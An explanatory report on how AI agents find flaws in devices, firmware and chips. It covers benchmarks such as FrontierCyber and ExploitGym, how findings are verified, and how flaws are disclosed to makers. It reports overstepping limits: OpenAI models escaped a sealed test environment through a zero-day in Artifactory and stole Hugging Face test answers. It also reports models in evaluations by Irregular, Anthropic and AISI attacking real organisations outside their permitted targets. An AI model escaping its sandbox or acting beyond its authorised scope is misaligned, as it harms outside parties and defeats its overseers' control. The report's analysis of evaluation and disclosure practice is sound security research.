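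An evaluator could make the same mistake with a device bought for a test. Buying that device does not give the evaluator permission to test other people's, but an agent that can contact the maker's live servers may reach devices in strangers' homes, however carefully the evaluator has isolated the one on the bench.

An agent can also underestimate a flaw. PentesterLab describes a flaw in Vinyl Cache, software that helps websites respond faster. One agent missed it, and another dismissed it as a crash the software would recover from. Further investigation showed that an attacker could use it to capture other people's requests and login credentials. An evaluator who relied on the second agent's assessment would have told the maintainers that the flaw was minor.

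### Telling the maker and telling the public

Phan published the exploit code and the technical report that Codex wrote, along with relevant parts of Samsung's source code. But Phan does not say whether Calif told Samsung, whether a fix exists or which other models have the flaw, so owners reading the post would learn very little about whether their own televisions were at risk.

Schlarp shared everything in his post with the makers, but he gives no dates and mentions no fixes. He published scripts for the devices and a request that defeats the desk light's protection. Publishing some of this is defensible, since one script lets Linux users update a microphone that otherwise needs Windows software. The attack request is harder to justify, because it mainly saves attackers the work of finding the flaw, and owners don't need it to follow his advice to keep the light off untrusted networks.

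Bishop Fox removed the key values from its account but left in the steps for recovering them, including code. A skilled reader with the same files could probably still recover the keys. The company does not say whether it contacted SonicWall, though it had already published its researcher's manual work on the same encryption.

Babcock used AI to help find flaws in router firmware and is publishing the work in stages. The first post explains how to get the maker's firmware running in an emulator, a method other researchers can already use on their own devices. Babcock reported the flaws to the maker, is withholding exploit details and reproduction steps until the maker's security team responds, and plans to publish a separate write-up of each exploit after coordinated disclosure.

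Bajaj and colleagues match the detail they give about each flaw to how far its fix has progressed. They explain the cause of the Linux flaw and show the fix, because the flaw is public and patched. For several Apple flaws still under review, they give only the general type and what made each one interesting. For the firmware flaws, they leave out anything that would identify the product.

They may have withheld more than they needed to. They do not say how many firmware images they examined, how many flaws they confirmed or how long the work took. These numbers would help readers judge how well the agents performed and would be very unlikely to lead an attacker to a product.

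### Flaws in security chips

In *MJOLNIR*, MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (2026) used agents to look for flaws in firmware and chip designs, including some that no update could fix. They targeted roots of trust, which are chips, or parts of larger chips, that make sure a machine starts only approved software. They studied three open-source projects: Caliptra, for data-centre chips; OpenTitan, used in Chromebooks; and OpenPRoT, firmware for servers. The agents worked from source code and simulations and never attacked a physical chip.

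Mjolnir divides the work among several agents. One summarises the project's security rules and its deliberate safeguards, some of which look like mistakes to an outsider. Others examine one file each and report possible flaws, and a sceptical reviewer rejects the weak reports. For each remaining report, another agent writes a proof of concept as a test in the project's own test system. The reviewer then checks that the test runs the real code and doesn't weaken that code to produce the flaw.

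Maintainers confirmed 64 findings as previously unknown security flaws. Of these, 37 were in Caliptra's runtime firmware and 27 in the other targets, including five in OpenTitan's circuit design. The 64 include repeats because the team scanned the Caliptra firmware several times and did not merge the results. Using approximate matching, the team found that the 24 findings from one model's three scans came to 16 separate issues, which alone would reduce the total to about 56.

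The team's definition of a security flaw is also broad, and includes missing safeguards that an attacker could exploit only with some further capability, such as physical access to the chip. More than one expert reviewed 56 of the Caliptra findings, including some from simpler agents used for comparison, and the reviewers agreed only 51% of the time. One reviewer gave more weight to whether a flaw was exploitable by itself. The team settled the disputes by rechecking the code. Even with the disputed cases excluded, all 18 remaining findings from Mjolnir's main model were genuine under the team's definition. But if experts with the full source code disagree this much about what counts as a flaw, an outsider can learn little about severity from the total alone.

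MacDonald and colleagues reported every potential and confirmed flaw to the maintainers before submitting the paper. They are withholding identifying details while the projects work on fixes, partly because some flaws may remain in chips already in use. Disclosure was probably easier here than with a router company, since Lundin works on Caliptra. Mjolnir also checks proposed changes in three root-of-trust code repositories, so developers can see its findings during code review, before a mistake reaches a chip.

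Withholding the details offers limited protection because the projects' code and Mjolnir are public. A scan cost between about $8 and $180, so an attacker could afford to repeat the search. A repeat scan might not find the same flaws, since 16 of the 25 issues found in five scans of the same firmware with the same model appeared in only one scan. But an attacker who kept scanning would find more of them, which is a reason to fix the flaws quickly even if nobody publishes the details.

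### What a single case can show

Phan's report describes only one success, but it is documented well enough to show that an agent with help can turn limited access to a television into full control. Codex had source code, a way in and people correcting it, and the report gives no evidence about how it would have done without that help.

A success also doesn't show how often the agent succeeds. Suppose an agent breaks into a device in only one out of twenty attempts. If twenty people each try once, there is a 64% chance that at least one succeeds, and readers will probably hear about that success but not the failures.

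Schlarp's five devices come closest to a fair sample, because he mostly took whatever was within reach. He concludes that hardware is now "almost universally" open to this sort of tinkering. His results make that plausible for desk accessories with little protection, but he does not say how many devices he tried. He mentions a few others and gives results for two, both successes. By contrast, in the abstract for *0days on a Shoestring* (2026), an OrangeCon talk about attacking consumer electronics with language models, the speaker expects "subpar" results from simply pointing an agent at a device and asking for new flaws.

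Typical difficulty is just as hard to infer from these reports. Researchers choose devices that interest them or that they already know can be broken, and they rarely measure how long a human takes with the same materials. The Bishop Fox comparison comes close to doing this, with a person taking several days and Claude taking a few lightly supervised sessions. But the person was working out an unknown format, while the people supervising Claude already knew it could be broken.

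Mjolnir's evaluation could measure a detection rate because it used a list of known flaws. The team scanned an older version of Caliptra's firmware containing 34 flaws that the maintainers fixed after the models' training data ended. Mjolnir found 10 with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 17 with Gemini 4 Argon, while the best simpler agent found 7 and 12. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, Mjolnir's agents initially spotted 18 of the flaws, but the reviewer wrongly dismissed eight of them. The write-ups about single devices had no such list, so they could not show how many flaws the agent missed or wrongly dismissed.

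The team also tested the effect of withholding the short description of what the chip must defend against. Every finding from the main model on Caliptra's runtime firmware was genuine when it had all of the project's background information, compared with about three-quarters when it lacked that description. A device test could make a similar comparison, for example by running the agent with and without the source code. Benchmarks such as FrontierCyber, which test agents on many devices under common rules, can measure success rates better than a single researcher's test of one television.

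## Benchmarks that set agents on real phones and routers

A benchmark is a set of tests used to compare different models under the same rules. Older hacking benchmarks no longer distinguish between the best models. On Cybench, a widely used one, scores rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025, according to Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*. Many older tests also use flaws that people have already written about, so a model may do well partly by remembering the answer.

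Irregular, a company that tests the security abilities of AI models, spent six months building an alternative and published the design in June 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* (2026). Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes tests on real phones, routers, databases, networks and online services, with their normal defences in place wherever possible. Nobody plants a flaw or tells the agent where to look. An agent that breaks into an up-to-date phone under these rules has probably used a flaw unknown to the phone's maker.

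### How Irregular sets up a test

Irregular calls each test a challenge and fixes three things before the agent starts:

- The environment is the system under attack, including its version, apps and settings. Installing one more app can open or close a way in.
- The objective is what the agent must achieve, such as reading the phone's messages or keeping control of it after a restart.
- The configuration is the agent's starting position: its access, tools and information, and how much time or computing it may use.

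In one phone challenge, the agent starts inside an ordinary app with no special permissions and must get a file from the Downloads folder. In a harder one, the agent can at first only send the phone a text message, and it must gain control that survives a restart. Irregular keeps the devices in racks and resets them, so every model starts from the same state. The researchers who tested single devices gave their agents very different head starts, which is one reason their results are hard to compare.

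### Flags and markers

Irregular verifies success by hiding a secret value, called a flag, where the agent can get it only by achieving the objective. In the Downloads challenge, for example, the flag could be in the file. An agent that claims to have broken in but cannot produce the flag has not solved the challenge.

Irregular also plants markers that show how far an agent got, because the flag alone can't distinguish a near miss from a complete failure. For example, a web browser has no legitimate way to find out which other apps are on a phone. Irregular installs an app with a unique name, and if that name appears in the reasoning of an agent that has only browser access, the agent has very likely bypassed one of the browser's limits. Irregular treats this as a sign of a previously unknown flaw, even if the agent never completes the objective.

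The marker shows that information leaked, but not how, so someone has to work out the cause before they can tell the maker anything useful. An evaluator who looks only at completed challenges could miss a real flaw that appears in the records of a failed run.

### Predicting difficulty and checking it afterwards

Irregular has to guess how hard each challenge is, whereas evaluators who plant a flaw roughly know. Before any model runs, Irregular gives each challenge a difficulty score and puts it in one of four bands (Easy, Medium, Hard or Elite). The score depends on things like the programming language, how much of the code the agent can read, how thoroughly other people have already searched it, how often flaws have turned up, how strong the defences are, and how many steps the attack will probably need.

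To score a device challenge, Irregular starts with the closest piece of software it can score. This is a browser if the attack comes through a web link, an app if the agent starts inside one, or the operating system if the attack comes over Wi-Fi. It then multiplies that software's score by separate multipliers for the route of attack, the objective and the device's settings. To use invented numbers, a phone challenge with a browser score of 20 and multipliers of 1.2, 1.5 and 1.1 would score about 40.

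Multiplying also compounds mistakes. If all three multipliers were 20% too high, the final score would be 73% too high, which could easily put a challenge in the wrong band. Irregular does not publish its multipliers or the boundaries between bands, so outsiders cannot tell how much this matters.

After the run, automatic checks confirm the flag and experts review the steps that need interpretation. An AI scoring agent helps read the records, using standards taken from expert-graded examples. Irregular then compares the predicted difficulty with the models' actual results. It warns against drawing strong conclusions from any single challenge. The prediction may be wrong or a model may have been lucky, so Irregular judges ability from the whole set.

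This is sensible, but it mostly shows what is difficult for models. Irregular does not report how long human experts take on the same challenges, so if every model fails an "Elite" challenge, readers cannot tell whether a specialist would need a week or a year, or whether anyone could solve it at all.

### Why each result needs a date

Makers release updates and secret flaws become public, so Irregular ties each evaluation to a snapshot, a dated record of the challenges, system versions, settings, checks and scoring rules.

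To compare models fairly, evaluators need to test them on the same snapshot and at the same time. Irregular gives the example of one model tested in June and another in September on the same snapshot. Someone may have published a relevant flaw or technique in between, which would make the September test easier.

### What the public report tells readers

Irregular says that some models completed challenges, others made partial progress, and the tests uncovered new flaws in several real systems. Its main example is a phone on which a model built "a novel multi-vulnerability chain to gain unauthorized access to private information". Irregular does not name the phone, its maker, the model or the flaws.

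From that phrase, readers learn that the agent attacked a physical phone, needed more than one flaw, combined them in a new way, and reached data it should not have been able to read. Irregular also explains how models approached the Downloads challenge. They looked for parts of the phone that might have the access they needed, chose a few, worked out how the code in those parts behaved, and searched it for mistakes. This account shows some of the skill involved without helping anyone find a particular flaw.

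Irregular is less careful in describing a challenge that begins with a text message. It names the built-in phone service that one model tried to exploit, but doesn't say whether the attempt worked. If the attempt did work, an attacker who read the description would know where to start looking for the flaw.

The report does not give the number of challenges, devices, flaws the models found, or models tested. It gives no success rates either, so the phone chain might have come from one run in two or one in two hundred. Irregular says that successive generations of models made "measurable jumps in capability", but does not publish the measurements.

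Irregular also doesn't report how severe the flaws are. Its description of the phone chain fits an attack that starts from a malicious app the owner has to install, but it also fits one that starts from a text message the owner doesn't open, which would put far more people at risk. Irregular doesn't say how many phone models have the flaws either.

Secrecy explains only some of these gaps, since Irregular could publish success rates for each difficulty band without identifying a phone. In June it promised a more detailed report on the challenges, scoring, results and disclosure process, but it does not seem to have published one by early December 2026. It also said in June that the first findings were going through responsible disclosure, but not when it had told the makers.

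### How disclosure can spoil a test

An evaluator who finds a new flaw has a reason to keep quiet about it. Once the details are public, a model can pass the test by looking them up or remembering them, so the test no longer measures discovery. Help Net Security notes that this can happen overnight. A company that sells evaluations would lose part of its product, but the device's owners need the maker to learn of the flaw as soon as possible.

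Irregular has not published the dates that would show whether this has ever delayed a report, so outsiders have to trust the evaluator. Evaluators do not always volunteer information. In August 2026, Irregular would not say whether a fault in its test environment had affected clients other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*).

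Disclosing a flaw can weaken the test, but less than it first appears. Future models learn nothing from a private report to the maker. A patch closes one way into the phone, but the agent can look for another, so the challenge may just become harder. Publication damages the test most, and it normally comes weeks or months after the report.

### Ways to reduce the conflict

An evaluator could replace each challenge when its flaw becomes public. Irregular adds challenges continually, and makers keep releasing new phones and routers. But each replacement needs a new difficulty estimate, and scores on the new set are hard to compare with scores on the old one. A replacement router may also have the same flaw, because makers reuse code across models. The evaluator would have to check for this before using the router as a new test.

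Another option, which Irregular calls a pinned build, is to keep a device on its old software after the maker releases a patch. The evaluator can then report a flaw at once and keep using the test while the details are private. After the details are published, the test instead measures whether an agent can exploit a known flaw. That is still useful, and Irregular labels it separately. Pinning removes much of the reason to delay telling the maker, but the evaluator still benefits from a long embargo and a vague public notice.

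An evaluator could limit the delay by promising to tell the maker within, say, seven days of confirming a flaw. It would also need to limit how long confirmation can take, or it could delay the report by leaving the finding unchecked. CERT/CC's and Project Zero's own publication deadlines start when they report a flaw, so they don't limit how long a finder can wait to report it. OpenAI's policy sets no deadline for reporting either.

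Suppose an evaluator plans to test five models on a phone over four weeks, and the first model finds a flaw on day two. The evaluator confirms the flaw on day five, reports it by day twelve, and finishes the other four runs by day 28, keeping its test phones on the old software. With a 30-day publication deadline, the details would normally stay private until about day 42. Unless the maker patches early or someone else publishes the flaw, reporting it promptly doesn't affect this round of tests.

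It is hard to justify holding back a report to protect future comparisons. An evaluator that reports a flaw does lose the chance to give next year's model exactly the same test, but by Irregular's own rule, the two years' results would not be comparable anyway. To compare the models, the evaluator would need to run the older ones again beside the new one, if they were still available.

Evaluators can also build their own private targets. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Zhang, 2026) presents SRE-Bench, which tests whether agents can work out what a program does without its source code. Experts spent over 5,000 hours writing 19 programs and used them to produce 262 test files with various protections against analysis. The best of five models, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 61.4% on average and fully solved 31.5% of the files.

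No outside maker or owner depends on these programs, so evaluators can keep the answers secret for as long as they like. The skill they test also matters for devices, because device firmware usually comes without source code. But each program took more than 260 hours to write, and a good score would not show that an agent can get past the defences of a real phone. Keeping the tests private also prevents outsiders from inspecting them. Irregular accepts the same drawback with another of its benchmarks, which it keeps private to avoid contamination, according to its *CyScenarioBench*.

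### Testing on flaws that already have fixes

An evaluator can avoid most disclosure problems by using old flaws. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) contains 898 flaws from widely used software, all of which the developers had fixed before they were included. Of these, 520 are in ordinary programs, 185 are in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and 193 are in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system.

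The agent gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It has two hours to turn these into an exploit that runs unauthorised code and retrieves a hidden flag. An AI judge then checks that the agent used the assigned flaw instead of an easier one or a published exploit. The main test turns off some standard defences, and the team later repeated the successful attempts with defences on.

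| Model | Retrieved the flag | Used the assigned flaw | Still succeeded with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |

Three other models exploited between 4 and 12 of the assigned flaws, and none succeeded with defences on. These results date from May 2026, so newer models may do better. The comparison is not quite even, because Mythos Preview had an extra file of instructions.

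ExploitGym provides the counts and rates that FrontierCyber's report lacks. Mythos Preview exploited 17% of the assigned flaws, and the paper shows how much the defences reduced its success. The 17% is an inexact measure of difficulty because some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit, models sometimes refused to try, and Mythos Preview kept finding exploits when the team allowed six hours.

However, an agent that starts with a description of the flaw does not have to discover it, and FrontierCyber's phone result is interesting because it involved discovery. Memorization is also harder to rule out, because some of the kernel flaws had published exploits that a model may have seen in training, even though the team restricted its internet access. Wang and colleagues point out that most tasks have no complete public solution, which reduces this concern, and the judge is supposed to reject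 copied exploits.

ExploitGym also has no iPhone or Android targets. An equivalent set of old router flaws would be more dangerous to publish, because many owners never install the fixes. A working exploit for one of those flaws might still give attackers access to thousands of home networks, whereas a browser flaw from last year affects few people who keep their browser up to date.

A benchmark built on old flaws still needs a disclosure policy, because agents can find other flaws while working on it. Mythos Preview retrieved 69 flags, and GPT-5.5 retrieved 90, by exploiting flaws other than the assigned one. Some of these may already have been public, since the software was out of date, but others could be new and still present in current versions. Wang and colleagues promise to withhold any new flaw until a patch exists or 90 days have passed.

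### Flaws in the test's own equipment

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym in a sealed environment where its models could install software packages only through a third-party program. According to OpenAI (2026), the models found a zero-day in that program, which nobody had asked them to attack, and used it to reach the internet and steal test answers from the AI company Hugging Face. Any benchmark with known solutions is vulnerable to this kind of theft, because someone may be storing the answers. In FrontierCyber nobody knows the solution in advance, although an agent could still try to steal the flag.

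OpenAI reported the zero-day to the maker, along with other flaws its models found during the review that followed. OpenAI's disclosure policy already covered flaws in outside software that the company uses internally. An evaluator also has more reason to report a flaw like this than one in a test phone, because it has no test item to protect and needs the patch for its own network.

OpenAI's first public statement, on 21 July, described the program by its function without naming it. On 27 July, in *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026), the software company JFrog identified the program as its own product Artifactory and announced a fix. OpenAI named Artifactory the next day. JFrog had already protected customers of its cloud service, but customers running their own copies had to upgrade.

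The Hacker News' *JFrog Confirms OpenAI Models Exploited Artifactory Zero-Day Before Hugging Face Breach* (2026) points out that OpenAI mentioned one zero-day in Artifactory while JFrog mentioned several, and that neither company identified them by CVE number. At least three of the CVE records that appeared on 27 July credit OpenAI researchers, but the records do not connect those flaws to the escape.

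Customers could protect themselves without knowing this, because they only had to install the new version. JFrog's release notes also let them judge how urgent the update was. The notes warned that an attacker could combine several of the flaws into a critical attack if the customer allowed anonymous access, which is off by default, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Used Exposed Credentials Across Four Services During Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

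## How a withheld finding is verified

An evaluator that withholds the details of a flaw has to convince both the device's maker and the public. The maker can see everything in private and needs enough detail to find and fix the fault. The public has to decide whether to believe the claim before it can see more than a little of the evidence.

The best records of this process come from software rather than devices. Anthropic publishes running totals of the flaws its models find in open-source projects. *Understanding Implicit Trust Errors in Core Carrier Networks* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes iFinder, a group of agents that searches for flaws in the central software of phone networks. Both teams mostly had source code and could start a fresh copy of a program for each test. Someone testing a router often has neither the source code nor a way to start a fresh copy.

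### From an agent's claim to a confirmed flaw

Suppose an agent testing a home camera claims that it watched the video without the password. The evaluator should read the record of the run, reset the camera, install the maker's current firmware, and repeat the attack from a computer that has never logged in. The agent may have seen the video only because an earlier step left a login open. Repeating the attack on a second camera helps rule out a faulty unit.

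iFinder automates some of this checking. One agent looks for code that uses data from a message without checking it. A second consults the phone-network standards to work out whether the program makes that check at an earlier step. A third writes an exploit, runs it on a test network, studies the logs, and revises it up to five times.

The team tested iFinder on software with 22 known flaws. On average over five runs, it found 15 of them and 21 other genuine flaws, and made 12 false reports, so a quarter of its reports were wrong. The first agent alone made 62 false reports. The second cut these to 19, and the third to 12.

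In those last 12 cases, the exploit crashed the program but triggered a different flaw from the one in the report. The third agent checked only that a crash had happened. People caught the mistakes by comparing where the program crashed with where it should have crashed. A camera that restarts during an attack could mislead an evaluator in the same way, so the evaluator needs to confirm that the reported flaw caused the restart.

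Some flaws are much easier to confirm than others. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) concentrated on memory errors partly because a standard tool can detect them while the program runs. They write that they sent Firefox 112 bugs found by an earlier Claude model, and that all were genuine. But according to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*, the internet company Cloudflare found many false positives in its own tests of Mythos Preview, and the problem was worst in C and C++, where memory errors are common.

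These results may differ because a model can test its guesses only if it runs the code. Much device firmware is written in C and is hard to run under such a tool, so device evaluators should probably expect more false alarms than the Firefox result suggests.

### How many of iFinder's flaws were confirmed

Lin and colleagues then ran iFinder on seven open-source programs and found 84 new flaws. They write that developers confirmed 83 and fixed 58, and that 81 received CVE numbers. In Help Net Security's *An AI tool found 84 flaws in 5G network software*, Ziyu Lin explains that people reviewed and reproduced every finding before reporting it, and sent a working proof of concept with each. The 99% confirmation rate therefore does not measure how often the agents alone were right.

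The 83 may also be too high. Lin said that the OpenAirInterface project had not responded to the reports, yet the paper counts all 18 flaws in that project as confirmed. Neither source explains why. Without those 18, the number falls to 65. None of the 18 has a fix, and neither do five flaws in another project, eUPF. That project acknowledged the reports but said that fixes depended on developers' time.

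iFinder needs source code, so the team tested two commercial networks by replaying exploits built for the open-source programs. One exploit, which diverts a subscriber's traffic to the attacker, worked on both networks. Two others could disrupt service on one of them. An evaluator could use the same method to check a closed device for a flaw in a shared component. A failed replay wouldn't show that the device was safe, however, because the exploit might only need adapting.

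The team names the open-source projects but not the commercial vendors. It does not publish exploit code for the new flaws and promises to withhold reproduction details for unpatched ones. But the paper explains the traffic-diverting attack step by step, although OpenAirInterface has no fix and one commercial vendor was still working on one. An attacker would still have to write the exploit code, but would already know what it had to do.

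### What Anthropic's totals mean

By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 flaws in 680 projects. "Disclosed" here means that Anthropic had told the maintainers, not the public. The total combines two routes, with different amounts of checking:

| Stage | Findings | What the number includes |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Every distinct crash or suspected flaw before triage |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 | Findings chosen for review, with serious ones given priority |
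| Confirmed as real | 6,009 | Also counts known flaws and ones the maker won't fix |
| Reported after outside review | 1,862 | Findings with a report written by one of the firms |
| Reported directly by Anthropic | 3,225 | May contain false positives |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | The maintainer replied, without necessarily agreeing |
| Known to be patched | 629 | A fix exists, but users may not have installed it |

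Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines the true positive rate as the share of firm-reviewed findings that the firms confirmed as real, which was 94.2%. This rate can't be applied to the other 31,590 candidates, because the firms did not review a random sample. It also doesn't cover the 3,225 flaws (63% of all those reported) that Anthropic reported without the same independent check, in some cases because maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings.

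A real finding can still be of little use to the maker. The curl project, which makes a widely used data transfer tool, received five findings from Mythos Preview. Garrity (2026) reports in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that three were false positives, one was a bug with no effect on security, and one was a vulnerability. Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable but slower measure than the true positive rate.

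The firms also agree more often that a flaw is real than that it is severe. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that reviewers gave exactly the same severity rating as Claude in 89% of 198 cases. The next month, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from outside firms, judged 1,587 of them real but only 1,094 high or critical.

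By September, some makers had published their own ratings. Among findings that both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the makers 51.3%, by Garrity's count. These groups of findings are not the same, and a maker may prefer a lower rating because it is less embarrassing. Even so, readers should treat an AI model's severity rating as provisional until someone who knows the product has checked it.

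Duplicates can inflate the totals too. Three of Anthropic's totals fell between October and November, mainly because many of the flaws it had reported turned out to be duplicates of its other findings. Garrity also found 18 flaws that the maker had patched before Anthropic reported them. If ten router models share one faulty component, a device evaluator could count one flaw or ten, and should say which.

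### What the maker receives

Under its disclosure policy, OpenAI typically gives the maker a summary of the impact, the affected versions, and reproduction steps or a proof of concept where possible. It may also include a ready-made copy of the test set-up. A second engineer reviews findings made by people, and automated findings are also checked.

A device report should also give the exact model, hardware revision, firmware version and settings. Because the flaw is in a physical device, the evaluator may have to lend the maker its unit or demonstrate the attack on a call. The proof of concept should do as little as possible, as with Schlarp's altered desk-light firmware, which changed only the light's name.

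The evaluator and the maker also need to agree on how many reports to send at once. Anthropic says a high or critical flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks on average to patch. At that rate, a small team fixing ten such flaws one at a time would need 20 weeks, longer than any fixed deadline in the main policies.

### Proving that a hidden report exists

The public can't check a report that only the maker has seen, but a commitment lets the evaluator prove later what it wrote. The commitment relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short string. The same file always gives the same string, and changing even one comma gives a completely different one. With a modern function such as SHA-3, nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string or to make two files with the same string.

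To make a commitment, the evaluator:

1. writes the report, *m*;
2. generates a long random value, *r*;
3. joins the two and publishes the hash, *c* = H(*r* ‖ *m*);
4. later publishes *r* and *m*, so that anyone can repeat the calculation and compare the result with *c*.

The random value prevents an attacker from guessing the report. Suppose the report were one sentence naming a router and a type of flaw. With 2,000 routers and 50 types, an attacker would have 100,000 sentences to try, and an ordinary laptop could hash them all in about a second and find the one that matches. If the evaluator adds a random 256-bit value, the attacker would have to guess that too, which is impossible in practice.

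The hash can show that the report hasn't changed, but not when it was written. If the evaluator publishes the hash where other people can save a copy, the earliest saved copy shows that the report existed by that date. A date that the evaluator adds to its own website is much weaker evidence.

Carlini and colleagues used commitments in April because over 99% of the flaws they had found were still unpatched. One commitment covers a proof of concept for bypassing a smartphone's lock screen. Readers learn the type of device and what an intruder could do, but not the maker or the method. The team promised to publish the documents behind the commitments within 135 days of reporting each flaw, but its list omits the phone flaw's reporting date, so readers can't work out the deadline.

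A commitment doesn't prove that the flaw is real or severe. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the hidden files "could be empty". A commitment also doesn't show that an agent found the flaw, unless the evaluator commits to the record of the run as well. An evaluator could also commit to a hundred guesses and later open only the correct one. To prevent this, the evaluator has to publish every commitment in one list and account for those it never opens.

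### Anthropic's ledger

Anthropic keeps such a list, which had 7,349 entries in November. An entry starts as a hash and a date. Once Anthropic has told the maintainer about the flaw, it adds the severity ratings and the discovery date. It reveals the project and the type of flaw only when the disclosure period ends. It never removes a hash, even if it withdraws the finding.

The ledger is weaker evidence of dates. Anthropic takes each commitment date from its own records and says this date can be earlier than when it computed or first listed the hash. Garrity found only two bulk updates in the ledger's first few months, so outsiders could not have seen many of the entries on the dates shown. Outside copies help confirm dates. Alan Coopersmith of Oracle posted Anthropic's first totals, but not the hashes, to a public security mailing list the day after the totals appeared.

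Anthropic's description of what goes into each hash does not mention an added random value. This probably doesn't matter for a complete entry, since nobody is likely to guess pages of technical description word for word. But Anthropic leaves a field empty if it lacks the information, so some entries may be easier to guess. The finding's identifier may provide some protection if Anthropic generates it at random. Adding a proper random value would remove the doubt with almost no extra work.

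Opening an entry can also put users at risk, because Anthropic has to publish the whole document, including the reproduction steps, to let readers check the hash. This is reasonable when most users have installed the fix, but it would be dangerous for a router whose owners rarely update. Anthropic partly avoids the problem by including only a hash of the proof of concept, so it can publish the report without releasing the program. A device evaluator could do the same with the reproduction steps, using a separate random value for each part, and reveal only the summary.

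### Criticism of the ledger

Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, and his September post ends with a pitch for the company's products. But readers can check most of his numbers against Anthropic's pages.

Garrity found that the dashboard listed 421 patched findings while the ledger showed 202. The site's list of CVE numbers had 70 entries, but the main ledger contained 82. Delays in disclosing findings may explain some of the differences, but he could not reconcile them using Anthropic's pages. In June, he had also complained that Anthropic published severity ratings without the factors behind them, such as whether an attack works remotely. Without those factors, outsiders can't tell why Claude's ratings are higher than the makers'.

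His argument about withdrawn findings is less convincing. He questioned the true positive rate because the ledger had more withdrawn and duplicate entries (247) than fixed ones (202). But Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it edits the details, because the edit produces a new hash. Some withdrawn entries may be genuine findings with corrected text. Outsiders can't tell how many were mistakes, because an entry withdrawn before its reveal shows only the hash and the commitment date.

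### Other evidence the public can use

| Evidence | What it supports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | A particular text existed by a certain date | The text may be wrong |
| Confirmation by the maker | The people who know the product accept the flaw | The maker may not answer, or may play down the severity |
| CVE number | The flaw has an official identifier | It doesn't prove that the maker agrees or that a fix exists |
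| Outside review under embargo | Someone else has examined or reproduced the flaw | Readers see only the verdict, often from a paid reviewer |
| Later publication | Anyone with the product can test the claim | It comes last and may help attackers |

A maker's confirmation is strong evidence that a flaw exists, because admitting it is usually against the maker's interest, but its silence is weak evidence either way. A CVE number doesn't show that the maker agrees, since the 18 OpenAirInterface flaws all have one even though, by Lin's account, the project never responded. The lack of a number is also weak evidence that there is no flaw, because maintainers sometimes fix flaws without publishing an advisory.

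Outside review is the most useful way to verify a finding while the device is unpatched. The reviewer can repeat the attack on a separate unit and say publicly whether the result matches the evaluator's description, without revealing how the attack works. Anthropic's outside firms do something similar for software, but Anthropic hires them and mostly publishes their verdicts as totals. Readers can judge a verdict better when the reviewer says which claims they tested and who paid them. Experts can still disagree about what counts as a flaw, as Mjolnir's reviewers did about half the time, so important claims merit a second reviewer.

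### Withholding counts as well as details

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, a postmortem published on 14 August 2026, covers attacks by AI models on real organisations during tests that Irregular ran for its clients, after a mistake left the models connected to the internet. The company described the attempts on one organisation's website as "a handful", but gave no total for the attacks or the organisations affected.

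Irregular did give one rate, saying that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. Without the number of simulations, readers can't work out how many incidents there were. The rate would mean at most one incident in 20,000 simulations, but up to 49 in 500,000.

In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, the computer scientist Alan Woodward objected that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader". Irregular had argued that the public disclosures all came from one underlying issue and were not materially separate incidents. Woodward replied that a shared cause does not make several incidents into one. He also noted that the company gave no dates or measurable criteria for its promised improvements. (Irregular does say it made sure the affected parties were told, which The Record's article overlooks, but it doesn't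 say when.)

Other organisations published counts without helping attackers. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents at three organisations. They involved six of 141,006 runs, according to The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026). Separately, the UK's AI Security Institute reported activity outside the permitted targets in 10 of 122 runs of its own tests. It listed 19 actions in those runs, two of them by a model from OpenAI.

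An evaluator can usually publish the number of runs, successes, confirmed flaws and reports sent to device makers while keeping every exploit private. The risk of helping attackers therefore doesn't explain Irregular's missing total or the counts missing from its FrontierCyber report, though its clients may have limited what it could say.

Reporting how many devices an agent broke into can help attackers if the evaluator also names the devices tested. If the evaluator lists five routers and says that an agent broke into four, an attacker knows which routers to examine first. The evaluator can avoid this by giving the total for a larger group of unnamed devices and adding the names once fixes are available.

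## What became of disclosed flaws in routers and cameras

Reporting a flaw protects a device's owners only if the maker works out which of its products have the flaw, fixes them and tells people. To measure how often this happens, Tay and colleagues ran public exploits against router and camera firmware, then compared the models the exploits worked on with the models the makers had acknowledged were affected. The study appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2026 and won a Distinguished Paper Award, according to Arizona State University's *Researchers race against routers and hackers*.

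The team argues that owners rely on an unwritten contract, under which the maker will:

- acknowledge every firmware version that has the flaw, including versions for models past support;
- release a fix for every version it acknowledges;
- make sure the fix works;
- release the fix before the details become public.

### Running 54 exploits on 566 models

Buying hundreds of devices would have cost too much, so the team used its own emulator, Greenhouse. It runs only the part of a device's firmware behind one service, such as the web page where owners change their settings. Greenhouse worked on 3,569 firmware images from 566 models by eight makers.

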